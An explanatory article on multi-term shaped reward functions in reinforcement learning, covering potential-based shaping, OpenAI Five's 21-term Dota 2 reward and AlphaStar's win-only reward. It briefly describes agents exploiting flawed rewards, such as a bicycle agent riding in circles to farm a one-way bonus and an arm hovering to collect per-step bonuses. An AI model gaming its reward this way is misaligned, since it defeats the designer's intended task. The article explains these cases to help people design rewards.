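# Multi-term shaped reward functions in game-playing and robotics agents

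## What is a multi-term shaped reward, and why do designers write one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error in an environment such as a video game or a physics simulation of a robot. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. A multi-term shaped reward combines several parts chosen by a designer, such as a reward for winning, a reward for gold collected along the way and a small penalty for wasted movement. Many of the best-known game-playing and robotics agents learned from such rewards.

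Training raises the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one attempt from start to finish), with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards, and so how far ahead it plans. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value at γ = 0.99 and about 90% at γ = 0.999.

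The reward at a single time step has the general form

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each rᵢ is a reward term, a formula that measures one thing, and each wᵢ is its weight. The weights determine how the terms trade off against each other. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step for moving at one metre per second and loses points in proportion to the sum of its squared motor torques, which is 200 when it walks. With a torque weight of 0.001, a step of walking earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a weight of 0.01, the same step earns 1 − 2 = −1, so the robot does better to lie still with its motors off, which earns 0.

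Many researchers never face this problem because they use benchmarks that come with a reward already written. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in a real application, the choice of reward becomes a major factor in whether the project succeeds. The weighted sum is the usual form even when a language model writes the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of systems that do this, notes that most reward functions in Python code are weighted sums.

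### Why not reward success alone?

The obvious reward for a chess program is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. This reward is sparse, meaning it is zero except at rare events. It exactly matches what the designer wants, but it is often very hard to learn from.

Suppose a game has ten rooms in a row, each with four doors. One door leads on and the other three end the attempt. The agent gets a reward of 1 for leaving the tenth room and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent picks doors at random, so it succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or once in 1,048,576 attempts. Every other attempt scores zero, whether the agent failed in the first room or the last, so the agent can't learn from those scores which choices were better. This is called the exploration problem. Designers can reduce it by adding a reward of 0.1 for each correct door. The agent then finds the first correct door after about four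 attempts on average, and if it keeps choosing that door, it needs about four more to find the second. At that rate, it gets through all ten rooms in about forty attempts instead of about a million. A real learner would need many more than forty, because training changes the policy only a little at a time, but still far fewer than a million.

Even after an agent first succeeds, it faces the separate problem of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. Suppose the agent spends twenty steps in each room before it goes through a door. A lucky win then leaves a record of 200 actions followed by a single reward of 1. Ten of those actions produced the win, but that one record doesn't show which ten, so a simple learning algorithm makes all 200 a little more likely. It can only identify the useful actions by averaging over many wins. *Automating Potential-based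 Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) gives the same two reasons for the trouble with sparse rewards. The relative size of the two problems varies by task. An agent that plays a two-player game against a copy of itself wins about half the time from the first day, so it sees plenty of wins, but it has no indication of which of several thousand actions won the game.

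The common remedy is shaping, which means adding terms that reward progress or good habits so that the agent learns faster than it would from the outcome alone. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox et al., 2023) describes how designers replace a sparse reward with a dense one, which gives informative feedback at most time steps, and then adjust it by hand until the agent learns well. However, the dense reward may no longer match the designer's intent. *A Bird's-Eye View* treats this as the central difficulty of reward design, and describes a range from rewards that are easy to learn from but encourage the wrong behavior to rewards that match the intent but teach the agent almost nothing.

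### Five kinds of term

The terms that designers write fall into five kinds.

| Kind | What it pays or charges for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The result the designer wants | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss |
| Progress | Movement toward that result | Metres gained toward a target |
| Event bonus | One particular thing happening | A fixed sum for destroying an enemy tower |
| Regularization | How the agent acts, as a cost | A charge for motor torque or abrupt actions |
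| Style | Resemblance to a chosen way of acting | A payment for matching a recorded gait or a human player's opening |

These categories overlap. Forward speed is an outcome term for a robot whose only task is to run, but a progress term for one that must reach a destination. The categories are still useful because they serve different purposes. Designers add progress terms and event bonuses to speed up learning, and would drop them if the agent could learn from the outcome alone. They add regularization terms because they want a gait that spares the motors, even if the robot moves more slowly. Style terms can serve either purpose: imitating a human opening may give the agent a good starting point for exploration, or the designer may want the agent to look natural.

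Designers need to be particularly careful about how often an agent can receive an event bonus. Suppose a robot arm receives a reward of 1 for pressing a button, which ends the episode, and a designer adds 0.01 for every step the hand spends next to the button. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a hand that hovers without pressing can collect close to 10. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes more generally that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or delayed endings. A milestone bonus given only once cannot accumulate this way, but it can still lead the agent to choose a route that passes the milestone over a better route that does not.

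### A bonus that an agent can collect forever

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal and received no penalty on the part that headed away.

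*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), illustrates the problem with a small numerical example. The bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal just past the fourth. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for each forward move between positions. A forward move now earns −1 + 3 = 2, while a backward move still earns −1. A lap of one move forward and one back therefore earns 1, compared with −2 before the bonus. Riding straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106, while riding fifty laps first earns 156. Without discounting, every further lap adds 1, so the agent always gains by delaying its arrival.

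Discounting can hide this flaw. At γ = 0.99, riding laps forever is worth about 51 and riding directly to the goal about 103, so the best policy is to go to the goal. At γ = 0.999, the laps are worth about 501 and the direct ride about 106, so the agent does better by never reaching the goal. A reward that worked can therefore fail when a designer raises γ to lengthen the agent's horizon.

The designer can fix this by subtracting as much for a backward move as the bonus adds for a forward one. The four positions get scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the change in score is added to the reward for each move. A forward move still earns 2, but a backward move now earns −1 − 3 = −4, so a lap of one move forward and one back loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

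### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a score to each state. Add to the original reward, for each move from a state s to a next state s′, the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The original and new rewards then have the same optimal policies, even if the potential is a poor or misleading guide to the task.

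The reason is that the added amounts cancel when they are summed. In an episode that runs through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted total of the extra reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after n steps the sum telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term is zero if the final state has potential zero. In an episode that never ends, it approaches zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

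Klassen's slides give the same argument one decision at a time. For every action in state s, the best return the agent can get by taking it drops by Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. The value of any policy in s also drops by Φ(s), so a nearly best policy remains nearly best. This matters in practice because training seldom reaches the optimum.

In the bicycle example, the extra reward for any completed ride from the first position is 9 − 0 = 9. This raises the total for the direct ride from 97 to 106 and the total for the ride that begins with fifty laps from −3 to 6, so the direct ride is still better. The goal has a potential of 9 instead of zero, which does no harm here because there is no discounting and every completed ride ends in the same place. If episodes can end in different places, an agent can earn extra reward just by finishing at a high potential. For example, a robot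 that falls over one step short of its target could keep most of the bonus for getting there. For tasks with episodes of finite length, Müller and Kudenko therefore set the potential of every terminal state to zero. They also keep the potential below 0.9 in a task where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The step into the goal subtracts the potential of the state before it, so a higher potential could make the reward for that step negative. The theorem would still hold, but the agent might be slow to learn that finishing is worthwhile.

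A good potential is a reasonable estimate of the return still to come. Klassen observes that if the estimate were perfect, the best achievable return from every state would become zero and learning would be easy. For a grid world in which each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, the slides use minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total reward for the remaining journey. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several common algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect on learning as using the potential as the agent's initial estimate of value.

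Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, potential-based terms are the only additions that preserve the best policy in every environment. Any other kind may change it, unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced several known shaping "bugs" to terms that were not potential-based.

Designers still use terms without this guarantee, partly because some terms are meant to change which policy is best. A torque penalty is one example, and it would lose that effect in potential-based form. The theorem is therefore useful for progress terms and some event bonuses, but not very useful for regularization. The practical gain can also be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the two forms on a humanoid robot and found that potential-based terms made learning only marginally faster, although they tolerated changes of weight better and so were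 easier to tune. Designers do borrow the idea loosely. OpenAI, for instance, trained its Dota 2 agents, OpenAI Five, partly on changes in a score of the game state.

### The reward and the task metric

The task metric is what the designer cares about, such as win rate or distance walked, while the reward is what the agent trains on. Booth and colleagues define the metric as a score for a whole trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions), whereas a reward function scores one step at a time. A designer should judge a reward by the metric its trained policy achieves, because changing the weights on the reward's terms changes the total reward whether or not the behaviour improves.

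Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested whether the task metric is the best reward to train on when it can be written as one, and found that it is not always. Borrowing from evolution, they called the metric "fitness" and defined the optimal reward as the one that leads a given learning agent to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. Because this definition depends on the agent, changing how the agent learns may also change the best reward.

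Their first experiment placed an agent in a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by 1 for each time step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and an agent that had drunk became thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn for 75,000 steps under each function. The best function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty, and 0.5 when it was neither. Hungry agents did better with a small extra penalty for thirst, even though thirst was not part of the fitness measure. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on hunger included such a penalty.

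Performance depended a good deal on the size of the thirst penalty, peaking at 0.04 and falling at higher and lower values. Rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive produced agents that drank plenty but ate too rarely, a milder form of the problem in the bicycle example.

An agent with unlimited time would not need the thirst term, because the best policy for a reward based on hunger alone already includes drinking when thirsty. The agents in the experiment had limited lifetimes and explored by taking random actions, so the thirst term helped them by giving feedback on drinking before they ate. In a second experiment, the agents had to open boxes to get food, but there was no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function still rewarded opening boxes during that time, so the agents were ready to get the food when it arrived.

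A training reward can reasonably differ from the metric because it can make up for limits in the learner. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* calls the search for such a reward the optimal reward problem. But this also makes rewards hard to interpret. A term for gold or foot clearance may reflect one of the designer's goals, or it may only make up for a limit of one particular algorithm, and a reader can't tell which from the formula alone.

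### Where else designers put their knowledge

Designers can build what they know into several places besides the reward, so an agent with a short reward did not necessarily work everything out for itself. A fair count of the hand-coding in a system has to include those other places.

Designers can script some decisions instead of leaving them to the policy. In a strategy game, hand-written code might choose which items to buy while the network controls movement and fighting. Designers can also train the network to imitate recordings of people before it learns from any reward, so that it starts from competent play instead of random actions. This alone can solve an exploration problem like the one with the ten rooms.

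Action limits narrow what the agent can try. A robot's policy may output small offsets from a standing pose instead of raw motor torques, which rules out most ways of falling over. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) describes work by Peng and van de Panne, who compared such choices in robotics tasks and found large differences in learning speed, final performance and robustness.

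Termination rules decide when an episode ends, and they act as hidden reward terms. If a robot receives 1 per step at γ = 0.99 and the episode ends when it falls, a fall loses it up to 100 points of future reward, even though the code has no penalty for falling. If the robot instead receives −1 per step, the same rule encourages it to fall early, because that stops the losses. Curricula are schedules that make the task harder, or the penalties heavier, as training proceeds. A designer might start the robot on flat ground and add stairs once it can walk.

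These choices can matter more than the reward. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024) reports an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, on robot benchmarks. On one task, the full set-up scored 7,554. The score fell to 5,237 with a sparse reward in place of the shaped one, to 705 without the rule that ended failed episodes early, to 67 with an unshaped action space, and to 0 with unshaped observations. The designers had chosen all these parts to work together, so the figures measure how much a finished set-up depends on each part and would not carry over to a different robot.

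## What did OpenAI Five reward?

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Small computer-controlled fighters called creeps walk from each base toward the enemy along three paths called lanes. Heroes fight creeps and one another for gold, which buys equipment, and for experience, which strengthens their abilities. Towers and other buildings protect each base, and a team wins when it destroys the enemy's central building, called the ancient.

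OpenAI Five plays Dota 2 with five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was trained by self-play. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones. A game lasts about 45 minutes and the network acts 7.5 times per second, so each hero takes roughly 20,000 actions before either team wins. The researchers wanted to maximize the chance of winning, but they added many other signals to the reward to make credit assignment easier.

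### The 21 terms

The final reward has 21 terms, sorted here into the five kinds from the previous section. All five heroes receive a "team" reward, while a "solo" reward goes only to the hero who earned it.

| Kind | Term | Weight | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Progress | Experience gained, per unit | 0.002 | Solo |
| Progress | Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | Solo |
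| Progress | Gold spent on items without using the courier, per unit | 0.0006 | Solo |
| Progress | Change in the hero's health, as a fraction of the maximum | 2 | Solo |
| Progress | Change in the hero's mana (energy for spells), as a fraction of the maximum | 0.75 | Solo |
| Progress | Change in the ancient's health, as a fraction of the maximum | 5 | Team |
| Progress and event bonus | Tier 1 tower | 2.25 | Team |
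| Progress and event bonus | Tier 2 tower | 3 | Team |
| Progress and event bonus | Tier 3 tower | 4.5 | Team |
| Progress and event bonus | Tier 4 tower | 2.25 | Team |
| Progress and event bonus | Shrine (a healing building) | 2.25 | Team |
| Progress and event bonus | Barracks | 6 | Team |
| Event bonus | "Megas": destroying the last enemy barracks, which makes the team's creeps much stronger | 4 | Team |
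| Event bonus | Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder once | 5 | Team |
| Event bonus | Death of the hero | −1 | Solo |
| Event bonus | Death of the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop | −2 | Team |
| Event bonus | Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| Event bonus | Last hit: the killing blow on an enemy creep | −0.16 | Solo |
| Event bonus | Deny: the killing blow on a friendly creep | 0.15 | Solo |
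| Regularization | Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | Solo |
| Style | None | | |

The reward for a building belongs to two kinds because a team earns two-thirds of it gradually, as the building loses health, and the last third when the building is destroyed. The lane penalty counts as regularization because it penalizes a hero for where it goes, although its purpose was to encourage exploration. No term rewards a hero for resembling a human player. In the post that introduced the system, OpenAI (2018) described the reward as mostly the metrics that people track to see how they are doing in a game.

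The weights are hard to compare at a glance because their units differ. A hero earns 6 points for 1,000 gold and 5 for winning, but all five heroes receive the reward for winning, so the team gets 25 points for a win and only 6 for the gold. The ratios between weights matter much more than their overall scale, because the training code divides rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation.

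The negative weights on kills and last hits correct for double counting. Killing an enemy hero brings gold and experience, which the agent is already rewarded for, and the designers thought the combined reward was too high. If a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience, those are worth 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, and the kill's weight of −0.6 lowers the total to 1.6. For a last hit, Berner and colleagues put the total after the correction at about 0.4, which implies that the gold and experience are worth about 0.56.

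Health has the only formula in the table that is not a straight line. A hero with a fraction x of its full health has a health score of

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

and the reward is 2 times the change in that score. The score is 1 at full health, about 0.72 at half health and 0 at death. Falling from 100% to 50% therefore costs 0.56 points, while falling from 50% to zero costs 1.44, and dying costs 1 more. The last tenth of a hero's health is worth more than four times as much as the first tenth. This matches how people play, since damage matters most when a hero is close to death. The designers set this formula once and never tuned it.

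### From raw points to the training reward

The code then adjusts these raw points in three steps.

OpenAI Five first subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. The ten rewards then always add up to zero, so the two teams can't both do well by leaving each other alone and collecting gold. A team benefits from gold only if it collects more than its opponents. The table has no term for defence, but the subtraction gives a team a reason to protect a tower, because each of its heroes loses 2.25 points when the tower falls. The subtraction also increases the reward for a kill, because the dead hero's −1 lowers its team's average by 0.2, which adds 0.2 to the reward of each of the five opponents.

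The second step shares rewards among teammates. If hero i has earned ρᵢ, its reward becomes

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τ · mean(ρ)

where mean(ρ) is the average over the five heroes on the team and τ is a number from 0 to 1 that OpenAI called "team spirit". At τ = 0 each hero keeps what it earns, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same amount. Suppose one hero earns 1 point and its teammates earn nothing. At τ = 0.3, that hero gets 0.76 and the others get 0.06 each. At τ = 0.8, it gets 0.36 and they get 0.16. The team's total is 1 in every case.

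A low τ makes it easier for a hero to learn which of its own actions worked, because its reward depends less on what the other four heroes do. A high τ better matches the real objective, which is for the team to win, even if a hero has to sacrifice itself. OpenAI therefore raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0 during training. In 2019 OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final code, and raised its τ from 0.3 to 0.8 starting on day 13. Rerun overtook OpenAI Five before its τ schedule reached 1.0.

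The third step multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes since the game began. Heroes grow so strong that one who struggles to kill a single creep early on can later kill many with one stroke. Late play therefore produces far more points, and without a correction the agent would learn mostly about the end of the game. The factor reduces the value of a tier 1 tower, but not of the win:

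| Time in the game | Factor | Tier 1 tower | Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 1 | 2.25 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 0.6 | 1.35 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 0.216 | 0.49 | 5 |

At 30 minutes, a win is worth about ten such towers. Discounting reduces this advantage, because a win is usually far away and a tower may be about to fall. Berner and colleagues express discounting as a horizon, the length of a time step divided by 1 − γ. A reward t seconds away keeps about e^(−t/horizon) of its value. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win ten minutes away counts for only 0.18 points, far less than a tower that falls now. With a horizon of 840 seconds, it counts for 2.4. OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds during training, so the agent learned almost entirely from the shaping terms at first and the win gained influence later. When the team resumed training a skilled agent with different horizons,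 longer ones raised its win rate, with diminishing gains up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes.

### Who set the weights, and how often did they change?

Team members who knew the game wrote the reward at the start of the project. Berner and colleagues report only minor tweaks after that, when new versions of Dota 2 came out, and say their first choice of what to reward worked fairly well. Their list of major changes to the system leaves out changes to the reward weights, so it doesn't show how many there were. But OpenAI also released a table of weights in June 2018, ten months before the match against OG, and comparing it with the paper's table gives a partial check on how much the weights changed.

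| Item | June 2018 | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the ancient and winning, in total | 10 | 10 |
| Deny | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Last hit | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Leaving an assigned lane | −0.02 | −0.15 per second |
| Death of the courier | None | −2 |
| Gaining the Aegis | None | 5 |
| Gold spent without the courier | None | 0.0006 |
| Rewards that shrink with game time | All | All except the win |
| Team spirit during training | 0.2 to 0.97 | 0.3 to 1.0 |

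Thirteen of the 18 terms from June 2018 have the same value in the final table: experience, gold gained, health, mana, kills, deaths, megas, barracks, shrines and the four tiers of tower. The numbers listed for buildings differ because the earlier table scored each standing building as its weight times (1 + 2 × health fraction). A tier 1 tower had a weight of 0.75, so at full health it was worth 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, as in the final table. The points for winning also total 10 in both tables. In June 2018 a team earned 5 for wearing down the ancient's health, 2.5 for destroying it and 2.5 for the win, while in the final table it earns 5 for the health and 5 for the win.

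Changes to the game explain two of the three new terms. Until August 2018, OpenAI's training games gave each hero its own courier, which enemies could not kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), a report on two games that the system lost to top players that month, describes the switch to the standard rule, under which each team shares one courier that can die, which gave OpenAI a reason to penalize losing it. The Aegis comes from killing Roshan, a powerful monster that the agent's version of the game did not yet include in June 2018.

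The lane penalty may not have changed. The agent takes 7.5 steps per second, so if the earlier penalty of 0.02 applied at every step, it came to exactly 0.15 per second. The June 2018 table added 0.16 to the gold and experience from a last hit, while the final table subtracts 0.16. Either OpenAI reversed the sign or one of the tables contains an error.

Exempting the win from the time factor was a larger change than any of these. If the ancient fell at 30 minutes, the old rule reduced the total from 10 points to 2.16. The new rule reduced only the 5 points for the ancient's health, so the total was 6.08. The old rule gave the agent much more reason to win quickly.

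OpenAI Five lost in August 2018 and beat the world champions, OG, eight months later. OpenAI (2019) attributed the difference to eight times as much training compute, so better reward weights probably don't explain it. By the match against OG, the system had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2, up from about 10,000 in August.

OpenAI Five beat good amateur teams despite a serious error in its reward. In June 2018, OpenAI disclosed that the winning version had trained with a bug that gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25. Fixing this bug and several others improved training.

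### Why the potential-based guarantee does not apply

Berner and colleagues based the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues proved leaves the best policy unchanged. Berner and colleagues note that the guarantees of potential-based shaping don't apply to their reward, but they don't explain why. The reasons are visible in the reward itself.

Ng and colleagues proved their theorem for a single agent. In a game with several players, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so the corresponding theorem is about Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that shaping preserves these equilibria if each player's extra reward has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and the potential Φ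 is zero in every state where the game can end. They also proved that any other form can change the equilibria in some games.

OpenAI Five's reward departs from this form in at least four ways.

The gold reward is the clearest violation of the rule. A hero earns points for gaining gold but loses none when it spends or loses gold, so a hero that loses 100 gold and earns it back has a net gain of 0.6 points. The same kind of one-way bonus made the bicycle agent in the previous section ride in circles.

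Another problem is that a nonzero potential at the end of the game biases the total return, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. OpenAI Five's heroes keep all the points they earned from gold, experience and towers when the game ends.

The discount factor is missing too. OpenAI rewarded the plain change in a score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which differs from the required form by a small amount at each step:

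Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping. The rest is a small reward at every step for being in a state with a high score. If an agent reaches a score of 1 and stays there, it collects 1 − γ per step, and the discounted sum of those rewards approaches 1 over time. The agent therefore has a reason to raise its score early and hold it, even when that doesn't help it win.

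Finally, because of the time factor, gains and losses no longer cancel. A hero that falls to half health at the start of a game loses 0.56 points but gets back only 0.34 if it heals at the ten-minute mark. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states that the classical guarantee holds for a potential that stays fixed over time.

At a fixed τ, subtracting the enemies' average and sharing rewards among teammates would keep potential-based terms potential-based, because both steps only add and subtract the players' rewards.

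The reward sometimes appears to have encouraged poor play. At one stage, the five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight anyone who came. This earned them more in the short term but less in the long term, because they gave up the gold and experience in the other two lanes. OpenAI responded by assigning each hero a random subset of the lanes at the start of each training game and penalizing it for leaving them before a randomly chosen time. In games against people, every hero could go anywhere. When Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without the assignments, they found little benefit, so the penalty may have been unnecessary by then.

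While debugging OpenAI Five, a team member found by accident that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero improved the agent. The new version won about 55% of its games against the old one, but its shaped reward was about the same. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this improvement because it raised the win rate without raising the reward. They could not explain why zero was a good value for those parameters, and random changes to the same parameters always made the agent worse.

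### Training on wins alone

OpenAI tested twice whether an agent could learn without the shaping terms. If those terms only help with credit assignment, it should be able to, given enough time.

The first test used an earlier system that played a one-against-one version of the game. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes its reward as a combination of winning and basic metrics such as health and last hits. OpenAI reported that a copy of the system rewarded only on whether it won or lost trained about ten times more slowly and stopped improving for a while midway through training. This copy reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, the level of semi-professional players, while the best agent with the shaped reward reached 90. TrueSkill estimates a player's strength from wins and losses, as chess ratings do.

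The second test used the full five-against-five game. Berner and colleagues switched off all the shaping terms and lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to one hour. A sparse reward needs a long horizon because a win 45 minutes away is discounted to less than a millionth of its value at 180 seconds, but only to about 47% at one hour.

The agent trained on wins alone reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. The five-player ratings use a different scale from the one-player ratings, with random play at 0 and the version that beat OG at 254. OpenAI's hand-written bot, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, scored about 100 to 105. The agent therefore beat the bot consistently, which surprised the team, but it needed much more experience than the baseline with the shaped reward. Other small runs with the shaped reward passed 175. Since a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate, a 20-point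 lead over the agent trained on wins alone would mean winning more than 95% of games.

The team watched the sparse-reward agent's games and judged that it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights late in the game. This would be expected if credit assignment was the difficulty, because late actions are closer to the result.

Berner and colleagues call the hand-written terms important for successful training, but in this experiment the agent learned competent play without them, only more slowly. The experiment doesn't show whether it would eventually have caught up. It was a single small run, and Berner and colleagues say elsewhere that their small experiments used batches an eighth the size of Rerun's. Four identical runs at that scale differed by only about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But a rating of 155 is far below that of professional players,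 and nobody tested whether rewarding only wins could raise an agent's rating from there to 254. The run also changed both the reward and the horizon, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

Self-play also helped by giving the agent plenty of wins to learn from, an advantage a robot that has to walk to a target doesn't have.

In at least one case, OpenAI found that it could drop a reward for a specific skill. Skilled players walk in front of their own creeps to slow them down, so that the first fight takes place closer to their own tower. OpenAI had used a dedicated reward to teach its one-against-one agent to do this. It reported that a later two-against-two agent, left training while a team member was on holiday, learned the skill without a special reward.

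### Testing team spirit

Berner and colleagues also trained small agents with team spirit fixed at 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Up to a rating of about 125, agents learned fastest at 0, where each hero keeps its own reward. At ratings of 150 and 175, the best value was 0.5. This supports starting low and raising the value during training. But the runs covered only about the first week of training, and the team's belief that 1.0 is best for a strong agent remained a hypothesis.

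The timing of the increase in team spirit seems to have had an unplanned effect. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that drops when its owner dies, and either team can then pick it up. OpenAI Five had no trouble when the designers added the item to the game in November 2018. Rerun had access to it from the beginning and got worse once its heroes started using it, but kept improving when the designers banned it. Berner and colleagues suggest that team spirit explains the difference, since it had already reached 1 when OpenAI Five first had access to the item. Rerun's rewards may have become too erratic to predict when such a valuable item changed hands. Berner and colleagues did not test this explanation.

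### What OpenAI scripted

The network didn't make every decision. When OpenAI Five beat OG, hand-written rules still controlled four parts of the game:

- **Buying items.** Each hero bought equipment in a fixed order. For items that a hero uses up, such as healing potions, a simple rule kept a certain set in stock until a set time in the game.
- **Choosing abilities.** Each hero improved its four abilities in a fixed order as it gained levels.
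- **Swapping items.** A hero can use only six of the items it carries at once. A rule kept roughly the most valuable ones in those six places.
- **Controlling the courier.** A script decided when the courier moved and what it delivered.

Choosing equipment is a substantial decision in Dota 2, and human players base it partly on what the enemy is doing. OpenAI Five did not have to learn to make this choice. It followed rules taken from the same hand-written bot that served as a benchmark. During training, the code varied the item and ability orders at random so that the agent would meet opponents with unfamiliar equipment.

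One of the scripts, which bought items, also relied on the network's predictions. Some items, such as the wards that reveal part of the map, benefit the whole team, and human teams usually have their poorest player buy them. The network learned to predict how each hero would rank in wealth at the end of the game, and the script used those predictions to choose which hero should buy these items.

Most of these scripts remained for historical reasons. OpenAI began with the network in control of a few actions and handed over more as the project went on. In August 2018, after the two defeats, OpenAI said it needed to remove the last of the scripted logic. It didn't finish, because the agent became superhuman first. Berner and colleagues thought the agent could have played even better without the scripts, but each handover took engineering work and carried risks. One example was buyback, in which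 a player pays gold to bring a dead hero back at once. When OpenAI first gave the network control of buyback, the network used it worse than the script had. The agent then began to change its whole strategy to suit games in which both sides misused buyback, and its rating fell. OpenAI had to introduce the new control gradually, in a growing share of training games.

OpenAI also limited the agent to 17 of the 117 heroes and removed several items that let a player control more than one unit at a time. Before a match, a separate program picked the heroes using the network's predicted chance of winning for each of the 4.9 million possible line-ups. It chose each hero to make the opponents' best reply as weak as possible.

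The designers randomized Roshan's health in each training game to help the agent learn to fight the monster. Weak agents could then sometimes kill it and discover the benefit, instead of learning early on to avoid it. This addressed an exploration problem without adding a reward term.

OpenAI Five used very little data from human games, and only to vary item orders, by drawing substitutes from the items people usually buy for each hero. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II during the same period, used human replays much more heavily.

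## What did AlphaStar reward, and what else guided it?

StarCraft II is a strategy game, usually for two players, who each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather the resources needed for buildings, fighting units and research. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they must send scouts to find out what the opponent is making.

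AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with all three races and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Its reward has no terms for resources, kills or buildings destroyed, so it looks much simpler than OpenAI Five's, which has 21 terms. DeepMind also rewarded some of its agents for following strategies from human games, and used human games in two other ways outside the reward.

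### A reward for winning, with no discount

AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it came only at the end of the game. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from about 10²⁶ possibilities, so this reward is very sparse.

The Blizzard score was available as a denser reward. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a research environment, let researchers choose between this score and the result of the game. The score is a running total that rises as a player mines resources and falls as the player loses units and buildings. It gives feedback throughout the game, but it correlates only partly with winning, and both players can raise it at the same time.

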